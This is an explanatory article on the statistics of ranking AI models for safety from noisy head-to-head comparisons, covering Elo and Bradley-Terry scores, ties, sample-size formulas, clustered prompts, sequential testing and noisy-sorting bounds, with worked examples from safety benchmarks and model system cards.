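# How many noisy head-to-head comparisons it takes to rank AI models on safety, and when Elo scores mislead

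## What a head-to-head safety comparison is and how it becomes a score

A head-to-head safety comparison is a single trial between two AI systems that ends in a win, a loss or a tie. Usually, two language models receive the same risky prompt, such as a request for help with a crime, and a judge decides which handled it better. The judge can be a person, another model or a fixed rule. Developers and researchers run hundreds or thousands of these trials and convert the results into one number per system, most often an Elo score, named after Arpad Elo, who devised the method to rate chess players. Readers normally see only the final ranking, but each verdict behind it was partly luck, and the scoring formula makes an assumption about how the verdicts fit together that may not hold.

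### Where the wins and losses come from

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers scored chatbots by having paid workers talk to two models at once. At each step, both models replied, the worker chose one reply, and the conversation continued. When a worker was unsure, the researchers discarded the comparison. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) applied the method to harmlessness. Workers had instructions to penalize evasiveness whenever both replies were harmless, so a model that dodged questions lost harmlessness points for being unhelpful.

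Other studies use a model as the judge. *HarmProfile* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pick the more harmful of two answers or declare a tie. The two answers respond to the same type of request but not necessarily the same request, so one of the models being compared may have had an easier prompt. On The Safety Arena, a public website, visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models.

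Chance affects a comparison at several points. A language model samples its words from a probability distribution, so the same model may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. The prompt is one draw from all the prompts someone could have typed. The workers in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* wrote their own, and no two conversations were alike. Two people may also disagree about the same pair of answers, and a model judge's verdicts can depend heavily on its instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that one model's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across twelve versions of the judge's prompt.

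In red-team matchups, the two sides have different jobs. An attacker tries to make a model misbehave, and a defender tries to prevent it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, describe a platform on which any attacker can face any defender over a shared target model. In each round, the attacker writes a prompt. The defender can block the prompt, rewrite it or let it through, and can also filter the target model's reply. A model judge then scores the exchange. Shen and colleagues plant made-up secrets in the target so that the judge can tell a leaked secret from one the target invented. In RedTeam Arena, a public jailbreaking game, the attackers are human. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the game, treats each round as a match between a player and a combination of model and prompt.

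It can be unclear who deserves the win in such a round. In one thirty-round run on the ACEA platform, a deliberately minimal defender achieved a perfect defense rate without blocking anything, because the target model refused all thirty attacks unaided. Sampling adds more randomness, since the attacker and the target both sample their output, as does the defender if it is a language model. The rounds also may not be independent, because an attacker can carry a memory of earlier rounds into later ones.

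Wins and losses can also come from a benchmark, which puts a fixed list of questions to every model and records which answers were safe. On each question, a model beats another if it answered safely and the other did not, and otherwise the two tie. *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports both an Elo score and a plain safety rate for each of 36 models. Outside safety, *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, converted the answers of 29 models into 633,252 wins and losses, and the resulting scores correlated with ordinary accuracy at 0.993. That is about what one should expect, since the conversion adds no evidence. *SALAD-Bench* used greedy sampling for the open models, meaning that the model always takes the most probable next word. This removes nearly all of those models' own randomness, leaving the choice of questions and the judge's mistakes as the main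 sources of noise.

### From results to a score

The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system one number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Put differently, if p is A's win rate against B, the log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)) equal a − b. An Elo score is this same strength on another scale. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) gives the usual conversion, 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × strength, so one unit of strength is worth about 174 points. With RA and RB for the two Elo scores, the formulas become

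P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((RB − RA)/400))

RA − RB = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

| Elo difference | Win rate of the higher-scored system |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 35 | 55% |
| 70 | 60% |
| 147 | 70% |
| 400 | 91% |

Only the differences between Elo scores are meaningful, because the baseline of 1500 is a convention. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates language models on ten games, instead sets the weakest model in each game to zero. A difference that looks sizable on a leaderboard can be small in practice. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), human raters put one model 22 points above another on harmlessness, which corresponds to a 53% win rate.

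Ties also need a convention, and the choice can change the scores greatly. The researchers of 2022 discarded unsure verdicts, whereas Arena, which runs the best-known public leaderboard, counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. In *SALAD-Bench*, Claude 2 answered 99.77% of the basic questions safely and GPT-3.5 answered 88.62% safely, so they tied on most questions. If ties count as half-wins, Claude 2's win rate is one half plus half the difference in safety rates, or 55.6%, which converts to a lead of 39 Elo points. (The published scores are 42 points apart, so *SALAD-Bench* probably used a similar method.) If ties are discarded, the same answers give Claude 2 a lead of at least 677 points. GPT-3.5 can have won at most 0.23% of the questions, the ones Claude 2 failed, and in that case Claude 2 won 11.38%, so the odds in Claude 2's favor are at least 49 to one.

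Elo's original procedure does not fit all the results together. It works through them one at a time, and after each comparison it moves both scores:

new RA = RA + K × (S − E)

Here S is the result for A (1 for a win, 0 for a loss, 0.5 for a tie), E is A's win probability implied by the current scores, and K is the step size, the most that one comparison can move a score. B's score moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. Suppose A's score is 1500, B's is 1430, and K is 32. A's 70-point lead implies E = 0.60. If B wins, A's score changes by 32 × (0 − 0.60), or about −19, which leaves A at 1481 and B at 1449. This single upset cuts A's lead to 32 points and its implied win rate from 60% to a little under 55%. If A wins instead, it gains only 13 points, because it was already favored to win.

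### Why the order of the games matters

This jumpiness is useful in chess, where players improve and decline, so recent games should count for more. A language model with fixed weights does neither, so the jumpiness adds error. If two models start at 1500 with K = 32 and each wins once, the order of the wins determines which one ends ahead. If A wins first, the scores go to 1516 and 1484. B's win then counts as a mild upset, so B ends about three points ahead. If B wins first, A ends ahead by the same margin.

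Three points is negligible, but the effect does not fade over a longer run. Between two equally good models at K = 32, each game shifts the difference in scores by around 32 points, and the formula pulls it back towards zero by only about 9% of its current size. The difference therefore keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation of roughly 75 points whether the models have played a hundred games or a thousand. The final scores may well suggest a 60% win rate between two equally good models.

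Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, demonstrated the problem with simulated votes. They generated 1,000 results between two models and replayed them in different orders. When the better model's true win rate was 60% or more, the scores were stable. Near 50%, a single pass could easily put the wrong model on top, especially with a large K. Averaging over at least 100 reshuffled orders steadied the scores. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, also report inconsistent rankings from Elo. Their appendix shows that the ranks of some models depended on K and could remain unstable even after many reshufflings. Reshuffling also removes only the noise from the order of the results. When the better model's true win rate is 51%, the weaker model wins most of the games in about a quarter of 1,000-game runs, and reshuffling can't reveal that this has happened.

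The cleaner remedy is to drop the updates and fit the Bradley-Terry model, which has no K, to all the results at once. The fit finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. It does this by maximising a sum with one term per comparison, so the order of the comparisons doesn't affect the scores.

Most prominent leaderboards now fit a Bradley-Terry model but still call the results Elo scores. Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers, began with Elo updates, averaged over 1,000 shuffled orders to stabilize the scores. In December 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced the switch to a Bradley-Terry fit. LMSYS reasoned that it had the complete history of votes and that most models stay the same. LMArena, the company that grew out of the project, released code that fits a Bradley-Terry model for all its leaderboards, and *Leaderboard Hacking*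 (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the site's "Elo" scores are rescaled Bradley-Terry strengths. The same is true of the game ratings in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* and the scores in *MemeArena* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which compares how well models understand harmful memes and adopted the fit because Elo updates depend on order.

A few projects still use online Elo. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) uses it with K = 32 and averages over 4,000 random orders, and RedTeam Arena uses an online variant. One advantage of online Elo is that it can track a system that changes, whereas a fit assumes that nothing changes. Companies do update models without renaming them. Arena at first pooled the votes for two versions of GPT-4. When it separated them, they scored 1201 and 1152, a difference equivalent to a 57% win rate.

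### When one number per model can describe the results

Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula always gives every model a score, even if the formula doesn't describe the results. The following true win rates for three hypothetical models, each row against each column, illustrate what the formula requires.

| | against A | against B | against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 60% | 57.5% |
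| B | 45% | – | 80% | 62.5% |
| C | 40% | 20% | – | 30% |

These win rates satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, which means the models can be put in an order (here A, B, C) where each model beats every model below it more than half the time. This is close to the minimum a ranking requires. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) notes that the Bradley-Terry model implies this condition, and that results from such models are hard to interpret when it fails.

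Strong stochastic transitivity is a stricter condition. The formula in *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) requires that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two win rates. Here that would be 80%, but A beats C only 60% of the time.

The Bradley-Terry model is stricter still, because it requires the win rates to be additive. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) defines this as giving each player one number such that the log-odds of every pairing equal the difference between the two players' numbers. Log-odds therefore add along a chain of pairings, so odds multiply. A's odds against B are 55 to 45 and B's odds against C are 80 to 20, so A's odds against C have to be 4.9 to one, a win rate of 83%. The table is additive only if A's win rate against C is exactly 83%. It satisfies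 the strong condition if that rate is 80% or higher, and only the weak one if it is between 50% and 80%. Below 50% there is a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, so no order of the three is correct.

The last column shows each model's Borda score, which *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) defines as the chance of beating an opponent drawn uniformly at random. This is the model's average win rate against all the others, with each opponent counted equally. B has the highest Borda score, although A beats B head to head, because B does much better than A against C.

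A Bradley-Terry fit also ranks B higher, provided every pair meets equally often. The fit sets the strengths so that each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. With equal schedules, a model with more wins gets a higher strength, so the scores rank the models in the same order as their average win rates. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, states this result as a proposition for models that all meet on the same tasks. This guarantee no longer holds when the schedule is uneven and the win rates are not additive. Hamilton and colleagues prove that the scores then depend on which models are compared with each other.

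The proposition can also be used to check published scores. If all the models in *SALAD-Bench* answered the same questions and ties counted as half, Elo scores and safety rates should rank the models in the same order. The orders differ on the questions that Li and colleagues had strengthened with attack techniques. Llama-3-8B was safe 61.92% of the time and had an Elo score of 1035, while Gemma-2b was safe 50.34% of the time and scored 1083. Sequential updates or an incomplete set of pairings could produce this reversal. It could also be a misprint, since the same table lists a score of 9918 for another model.

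The number of comparisons needed for a reliable safety ranking depends above all on the gap, written Δ, which is how far a win rate is from one half. The 22-point Elo difference in *Collective Constitutional AI* corresponds to a gap of about 0.03, and it was only just statistically significant with 500 comparisons for each pair of models.

One number per model may also be unable to represent the results, and more data may not fix that. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) points out that even if the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly within each category of prompts, the win rates pooled across categories generally fit no single set of scores. Safety prompts come in many categories. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) looked for a single underlying tendency to refuse harmful requests in the results of 81 models on HELM Safety, a collection of safety benchmarks,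 and could not find one. Three of the four relevant datasets were saturated, so the models differed too little to test for it. On the fourth, HarmBench, the evidence favored treating the different harmful behaviors separately. This evidence comes from one release of one benchmark and a convenience sample of models, so it is far from conclusive, but it is enough to put the burden of proof on whoever publishes a single score.

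## How many comparisons show which of two models is safer

When a developer calls a model "safer than its predecessor", the claim amounts to a better score on a set of tests that someone built, according to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). Comparing only two models requires no assumption about how several results fit together, so the remaining question is whether the better score could be due to luck.

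### The sample size for one pair

Suppose models A and B have n independent, decisive comparisons, and A's true win rate is p. The number of comparisons A wins then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. A's share of the wins varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). If the models are equally good, p is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5/√n, or 5 percentage points after 100 comparisons.

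A test can go wrong by finding a difference between equally good models (a false alarm) or by missing a real one. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, counting both directions, and a 20% chance of a miss, which they call 80% power. Keeping false alarms to 5% means ignoring any share of wins within 1.96 standard deviations of one half. For the better model to clear that threshold in 80% of runs, its true win rate has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations further out. The gap must therefore equal the two distances added together:

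Δ = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / √n

Solving for n gives

n = (0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / Δ²

For close models, the numerator is just under 2, so n ≈ 2/Δ². The gap is squared because noise shrinks only with the square root of n. Detecting a gap half as large requires half the noise, which takes four times as many comparisons.

| Win rate of the better model | Gap Δ | Elo difference | Decisive comparisons needed |
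|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.20 | 147 | 47 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 70 | 194 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 35 | 783 |
| 53% | 0.03 | 21 | about 2,180 |
| 51% | 0.01 | 7 | about 19,600 |

A hundred comparisons are too few to reliably detect a 60% win rate. Two equally safe models can split 100 comparisons 58 to 42 by chance, and a model needs at least 61 wins for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in an exact two-sided test. A model with a true win rate of 60% gets that many wins a little less than half the time.

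Guessing which model is safer takes fewer comparisons than showing that it is. If the safer model wins 60% of comparisons, it has a 95% chance of being ahead after 65. But one of two equally safe models would also be ahead after 65 comparisons, so a narrow lead isn't enough to tell whether the models differ. Telling these cases apart takes the larger numbers of comparisons in the table.

### Most safety comparisons are ties

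The table counts only decisive comparisons. When both models behave well, most prompts end in a tie, and a tie carries no information about which model is better. Suppose a benchmark records whether each answer was safe, A fails on 2% of prompts, and B fails on 4%. If their failures are unrelated, the results break down as follows:

- A fails and B does not: 0.02 × 0.96 = 1.92% of prompts
- B fails and A does not: 0.04 × 0.98 = 3.92% of prompts

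Only 5.84% of the prompts are decisive, and B loses 67% of those. Detecting a 67% win rate takes about 65 decisive comparisons, which requires about 1,100 prompts. Even though B fails twice as often as A, it takes this many prompts because both models refuse most of them.

The test needs more prompts as models improve. If the failure rates fall to 1% and 2%, B still loses about two thirds of the decisive comparisons, but these are half as common, so the same test takes about 2,200 prompts. Making the judge pick a winner every time wouldn't help, because a preference between two refusals reflects tone or helpfulness rather than which model fails less often.

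Discarding the ties and testing the rest against a fair coin is a standard procedure called McNemar's test. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the total number of prompts it needs. With d for the share of decisive prompts and g for the difference between the failure rates, it becomes

N = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)² before rounding. For failure rates of 2% and 4% this gives about 1,140, close to the sum above. The formula also held up on real data. Kotawala took three pairs of models with known results, drew random samples of the prescribed size, and found a significant difference in 80% to 83% of the draws, against a target of 80%.

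Assuming that failures are unrelated is pessimistic, since models tend to fail on the same prompts. In the extreme case, B fails on every prompt that A fails on and on another 2% of prompts. B then loses every decisive comparison, six losses are enough for statistical significance, and about 400 prompts give an 80% chance of seeing six. This overlap in failures is a good reason to give both models the same prompts. Kotawala found that, across 40 pairs of models on ordinary capability benchmarks, the paired test typically needed less than half as many prompts as a standard formula for unpaired samples gives.

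Researchers sometimes take the sample size from a calculator for unpaired data and multiply it by one minus the correlation between the two models' results. With three of the five tools and formulas that Kotawala checked, this gives half the correct number. For example, for accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, it gives 515 prompts instead of 1,028.

### The same sum for released models

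Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how often five Claude models answered harmful requests without facilitating the harm. The prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic tested the models through the API, with no system prompt, and on claude.ai, where the system prompt adds safety instructions. Subtracting the reported rates from 100% gives the failure rates. The rest of this table is calculated from those failure rates, assuming failures are unrelated.

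| Safer model, other model | Setting | Failure rates | Decisive prompts | Decisive comparisons needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Fable 5.1 | API | 3.66%, 5.33% | 8.6% | 206 | 2,400 |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5 | claude.ai | 0.47%, 1.46% | 1.9% | 27 | 1,400 |
| Sonnet 5, Opus 5 | API | 3.33%, 3.66% | 6.7% | 3,280 | 49,000 |
| Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | claude.ai | 0.46%, 0.47% | 0.9% | 67,000 | 7.3 million |

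Opus 5 is safer than Fable 5.1 through the API but less safe on claude.ai. A few thousand prompts are enough to establish both differences. Which model is safer depends on the system prompt, and more data would not change that. In the last row, Fable 5 may be very slightly safer than Fable 5.1 on claude.ai, but the difference is only about one failure in 10,000 prompts, and no realistic test could show it.

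If the card's margins of error are 95% intervals, they imply that Anthropic had roughly 3,600 independent responses from Fable 5.1 through the API and more than 50,000 each from Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. That is enough for the first row and only just enough for the third.

Longer conversations are much harder to compare. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm through the API, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time and Claude Mythos 5 54% of the time, each with a margin of error of 14 points. Establishing a six-point difference at these rates takes about 1,070 conversations per model, but a 14-point margin corresponds to fewer than 50. Anthropic describes the two models' overall performance in this area as comparable, and the data can't support much more than that.

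### When a thousand comparisons count as two hundred

These calculations all assume that each comparison is independent of the others. Safety tests often break this assumption by including many variations on one idea, which are quicker and easier to produce than new prompts. Ten prompts from one template tend to succeed or fail together, so the tenth adds little information to the first nine.

The usual correction is the design effect:

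design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of comparisons in a cluster, such as all those whose prompts come from one template. ICC, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how similar the results within a cluster are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). Dividing the total number of comparisons by the design effect gives the effective number.

In Anthropic's new test of influence operations, a simulated user gradually tries to enlist the model in a covert campaign. The test runs each of its 16 scenarios ten times, for a total of 160 conversations. If the ICC were 0.3, the design effect would be 3.7, and the 160 conversations would provide about as much information as 43 independent ones. Writing 16 more scenarios would then add far more information than running each existing one another ten times.

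Repeated samples on one prompt work the same way. Suppose researchers sample ten responses to each of 100 prompts and the ICC is 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 results count as about 180 independent ones. Repetition measures how often a model fails on a particular prompt, which matters if users can try again, but it can't show how the model handles prompts outside the test set.

Verdicts from the same judge are also clustered. If one worker rates 50 pairs and slightly prefers curt refusals, that preference affects all 50 verdicts. An ICC of only 0.05 gives a design effect of 3.45. Hiring more workers reduces the influence of any one worker's preferences, but when a single model judges everything, its quirks affect every comparison and a larger sample doesn't average them out.

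Whole subject areas can also form clusters. Most of Fable 5.1's deficit against Opus 5 through the API came from requests about illegal substances, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse and then continue into practical detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slightly lower harmless rate than Opus 5's, again mainly because of illegal substances. A test set with fewer drug questions would have shown smaller differences in both cases. The 2,400 prompts in the first row of the table would therefore establish a difference only for the mix of topics tested, not for harmful requests in general.

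### How many published rankings pass the test

Kotawala applied the sample-size formula to two public leaderboards. Both measure accuracy on academic questions, not safety, but the same statistics apply when answers are scored as safe or unsafe instead of right or wrong. For each pair of models, Kotawala took the observed difference and calculated how many prompts a test would need to detect a difference of that size with 80% power. If the benchmark has fewer prompts than that, the pair is unresolved.

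On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, five models on four benchmarks gave 40 comparisons, and 11 were unresolved. Those 11 included all seven pairs within two percentage points of each other and four of the ten pairs between two and five points apart. Every pair more than five points apart was resolved. On MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with 12,032 questions, Kotawala compared each of the top ten models with the next one down, and four of the nine pairs were unresolved.

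In one of the 11, Gemma-7B ranked above Llama-3-8B by only 0.46 percentage points on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning with 10,042 questions. The models tied on all but 544 questions, of which Gemma won 295 and Llama won 249. The difference is statistically significant at the conventional 0.05 level by the usual approximation (p = 0.049) but not by the exact test (p = 0.054). Reliably detecting a difference this small would take about 20,000 questions.

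An unresolved difference can still be statistically significant. A difference counts as resolved only if it is at least 2.80 standard errors from zero, whereas significance requires only 1.96. One of the four unresolved MMLU-Pro pairs is significant, with a p-value of 0.008. By the usual standard, then, three of the nine adjacent pairs were undecided, which is still a lot for a benchmark with 12,000 questions.

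When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro as clusters, the number of unresolved pairs rose from four to six. The typical intraclass correlation was only about 0.001, but with around 860 questions per subject, even that nearly doubles the required sample. In the most striking case, a pair 6.6 points apart needed 433 questions if the questions were independent, but 13,621 after correcting for clustering, because the difference came largely from particular subjects.

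How far to trust the figure of six depends on what the ranking is meant to show. If it covers only these 14 subjects in these proportions, the subjects are a fixed part of the test and the correction is unnecessary. The correction matters if the subjects represent a wider range of knowledge, as the policy areas in a safety benchmark usually represent everything users might ask. The count also depends on how the questions are clustered. Splitting each subject in half left five pairs unresolved, and grouping questions by difficulty left all nine unresolved. The difficulty result deserves little weight because Kotawala measured difficulty by how well the same ten models did.

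Failing to find a difference between two models also doesn't prove that they are equally safe. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) allows three verdicts on an updated model: better, worse, or unchanged within a stated tolerance. A verdict of "unchanged" needs its own evidence. If two models each fail on 2% of prompts, independently of each other, it takes about 3,400 prompts to show that their failure rates differ by less than one percentage point, so finding no difference on 200 prompts is almost no evidence that the rates are that close.

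### Stopping when the result looks significant

Checking the results as they come in and stopping once the difference reaches significance saves money on comparisons, but it raises the chance of a false alarm above 5%. Between two equally good models, the lead drifts up and down by chance, and each look is another opportunity to catch it at a high point. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% with five evenly spaced looks, 19% with ten, and 25% with 20. Someone who keeps adding comparisons and checking without limit will eventually find a "significant" difference between two identical models.

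One remedy is to fix the number of looks at the results in advance and apply a stricter threshold at each. With five looks, requiring p below about 0.016 every time keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. But the number of looks can't change later, and a public leaderboard has no natural last look. Other tests are "anytime valid", meaning that the false-alarm rate stays below its limit no matter when the researcher stops.

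Many sequential tests work like a betting game. The researcher starts with $1 and bets at even odds on which model will win each decisive comparison. If the models are equally good, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the balance ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. The researcher can therefore check the balance after every comparison and declare a difference once it reaches $20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

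For example, a bettor could put 50 cents on A having a 60% win rate and 50 cents on B having one. The first stake grows by 20% whenever A wins and shrinks by 20% whenever B wins, and the second does the reverse. After 100 comparisons, the balance is above $20 if either model has won at least 65. A single planned test would require 61 wins, so being able to stop at any time requires four more wins at that point. If A's true win rate is 60%, the balance reaches $20 after about 190 comparisons on average, roughly the fixed sample size in the first table.

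This strategy's weakness is that it assumes the gap in advance. If A's true win rate is 55%, the gains and losses on the first stake almost cancel out, and the balance may never reach $20. Kotawala therefore spreads the stake evenly over 98 win rates, from 1% to 99% but leaving out 50%. In simulations based on two real pairs, this test took 1.8 to 2.3 times as many prompts on average as the fixed-size formula prescribes. That ratio somewhat overstates the test's disadvantage, because the test detected the difference in 97% to 100% of runs, while the formula aims for only 80%. A fixed-size test with 97% power would need 1.9 times as many prompts as one with 80% power.

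Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, start from an ordinary planned test. At each step they calculate the probability that the planned test would end in a significant result if the remaining data came from equally good models, and they stop once it is high enough. Suppose the plan is 194 comparisons, and A must win 111 for a significant result. If A has won 75 of the first 100, it needs only 36 of the remaining 94. It would win at least that many about 99% of the time even if the models were equally good, so there is little reason to run the remaining comparisons.

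Early stopping saves the most testing when the models are far apart, but people usually argue about the order of models that are close. For close models, the survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) warns that even a sequential test may need almost the whole benchmark.

Sequential tests don't solve the problem of clustered prompts. The betting argument requires each new comparison between equally good models to be a fair bet given everything seen so far. The tenth prompt from a template isn't a fair bet if the first nine have already revealed which model wins on that template. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether vision models understand stock-price charts, handles this by combining the results from each episode into one score and placing one bet per episode. A safety test built from templates would similarly place one bet per template, however many prompts each one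 generates.

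## How many comparisons put a whole set of models in order

A ranking of ten models orders all 45 pairs among them. If the models have a consistent order, getting the nine pairs of neighbours right is enough, because the order of the other 36 follows from those nine. But neighbours tend to be the hardest models to tell apart, and a mistake in any of the nine pairs makes the ranking wrong.

### A budget for ten models

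Suppose each of the ten models beats the one ranked just below it in 55% of decisive comparisons. The formula for two models gives 783 comparisons per pair, or about 7,000 for the nine neighboring pairs. That isn't enough to order the whole set reliably, because if each test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference, all nine succeed only 13% of the time. If the models were all equally good, nine independent tests at the 5% level would also produce at least one false alarm 37% of the time.

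To hold the total false-alarm rate to 5%, each test can have a rate of only 5%/9, or about 0.56%. For an 80% chance that all nine succeed, each needs a 97.6% chance. These stricter requirements replace 1.96 with 2.77 and 0.84 with 1.97 in the two-model formula:

n = (0.5 × 2.77 + 0.4975 × 1.97)² / 0.05² ≈ 2,240

Testing the nine neighbouring pairs therefore takes about 20,000 comparisons, even if the researchers know in advance which order to test. If they don't, any of the 45 pairs could turn out to be neighbours. They can then compare all 45 equally often, fit a Bradley-Terry model and correct for 45 tests. This takes roughly 30,000 comparisons and works only if the win rates are additive.

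Researchers need only about 14,000 comparisons if they commit to publishing either the complete order or nothing. A wrong order has at least one pair the wrong way round, and it would be published only if that pair passed its test. Testing each pair at the ordinary 5% level therefore limits the chance of publishing a wrong order to 5%. However, if one pair fails its test, the researchers can't report the eight that passed.

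The number of prompts needed depends on how many the pairs can share. If 6% of prompts are decisive for each pair, as in the earlier example of two models that fail on 2% and 4% of prompts, each pair needs about 38,000 prompts to produce 2,240 decisive comparisons. When all ten models answer the same prompts, the same 38,000 are enough for all nine pairs. Using a separate set for each pair would bring the total to about 345,000.

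Most of the 20,000 comparisons go towards proving the order, because finding it takes far fewer. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) analyses a simple rule: keep comparing two models until one is a set number of wins ahead. If the better model is known to win 55% of the time, a lead of 26 wins keeps the chance of error below 5%/9. Reaching that lead takes about 260 comparisons on average, or 2,340 for nine pairs. However, the rule always produces a winner, even when two models are equally good. One of them will still get 26 wins ahead, after 676 comparisons on average, but which one does is down to chance. The extra comparisons in the 20,000 guard against mistaking such a result for a real difference.

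### How the cost grows with the number of models

Computer scientists know this problem as noisy sorting: putting a list in order when each comparison may give the wrong answer. Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994), in *Computing with Noisy Information*, worked out how the cost grows when comparisons have a fixed accuracy. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, restate the result with the gap included. The number of comparisons is of the order of

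(n / Δ²) × log(n/δ)

where n is the number of models, Δ is the smallest gap between any two of them, and δ is the accepted probability of a wrong ranking. "Of the order of" means up to a constant factor. Some method achieves this rate, and in the hardest cases no method can improve on it by more than a constant.

For ten models with Δ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the expression comes to about 21,000. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so its closeness to the budget above is a coincidence. It is more useful for showing how the number of comparisons changes. Going from ten models to 20 multiplies that number by about 2.3, and halving the smallest gap quadruples it. Cutting the accepted error from 5% to 1% adds only about 30%.

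The factor 1/Δ² is the same as for two models, and the factor n appears because each of the n models has to be placed. The logarithm appears because about n placements could go wrong, so the probability of error in each one has to be at most about δ/n. The chance that most comparisons favour the wrong model falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so a logarithmic increase in that number is enough to make each placement that reliable.

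An obvious method would be to take an ordinary sorting procedure, which makes about n log n comparisons, and repeat each one until its majority verdict is trustworthy. That costs an extra factor of log n. Feige and colleagues avoid it by letting the search correct its own mistakes. They add models to a sorted list one at a time, and each new model goes through these steps:

1. The search starts with the whole list as the range of possible positions.
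2. It compares the new model with the two models at the ends of the current range, to check that it really belongs between them.
3. If a result contradicts the range, an earlier step was probably wrong, and the search goes back to the previous, wider range.
4. Otherwise, it compares the new model with the one in the middle and continues in the upper or lower half.

Each step is more likely to go in the right direction than the wrong one, so the search drifts towards the correct position. After a number of steps proportional to log(n/δ), the risk of a wrong placement falls to δ/n.

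Gu and Xu found the exact constant in the number of comparisons needed to sort a long list when every comparison has the same chance of error. It is the sum of two terms, one for finding the order and one for checking neighbouring models. When the better model wins 55% of the time, the first term is about four times the second. A single comparison at that win rate gives only 0.0072 bits of information, and specifying an order of ten models takes 21.8 bits. Even a perfect method would therefore need about 3,000 comparisons if every pair were that close.

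### Each model's cost depends on its closest rival

The 1994 formula applies the smallest gap to all n models. This is too pessimistic when two models are nearly tied and the rest are far apart. Ren and colleagues replace it with a sum that has one term per model:

Σ (1/Δᵢ²) × (log(n/δ) + log log(1/Δᵢ))

Here Δᵢ is the gap between model i and its closest rival. Suppose two of ten models split their comparisons 51 to 49, while every other gap between neighbours is 0.10. The old formula, n/Δ², gives 10/0.01² = 100,000. In the new formula, the two close models contribute 10,000 each and the other eight contribute 100 each, for a total of 20,800. The two close models account for 96% of that total, so whoever pays for the comparisons might well prefer to report them as tied.

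The log log term is there because the gaps aren't known in advance. It is small, equal to 1.1 for a gap of 0.05, compared with 5.3 for log(n/δ) in the ten-model example. The procedure that achieves the bound inserts models one at a time, like the 1994 method, but starts with a large estimate of the gap between the new model and its closest rival. If the estimate is too large, the attempt will very probably end in "unsure" instead of a wrong placement. The procedure then repeats the attempt with a smaller estimate and more comparisons.

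Adding up the known number of comparisons needed to order each of the n − 1 pairs of neighbours doesn't prove that no method can do much better, because one comparison may help to settle several pairs. For example, a method can learn about A and B by comparing each of them with C. Ren and colleagues therefore construct two successively easier problems in which such indirect evidence helps less and less. Any method that solves the ranking problem also solves the easier ones, so ranking needs at least as many comparisons as the easiest problem, whose minimum they can calculate.

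The upper and lower bounds match, up to a constant, if strong stochastic transitivity holds and either the gaps are not too unequal or δ is very small. Without strong transitivity, a model's closest rival may not be its neighbour in the ranking. In the earlier example of three models, C's neighbour is B, with a gap of 0.30, but its closest rival is A, with a gap of 0.10. The lower bound uses the 0.30 gap and the upper bound uses the 0.10 gap. Ren and colleagues leave open which bound is closer to the number of comparisons actually needed.

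### What the bounds assume

Ren and colleagues assume that comparisons are independent, that a unique correct order exists, and that a higher-ranked model beats a lower-ranked one more than half the time. The last two assumptions amount to weak stochastic transitivity with no exact ties. Ren and colleagues call these assumptions minimal, because no method can find the correct order if none exists, but they are still demanding for safety tests.

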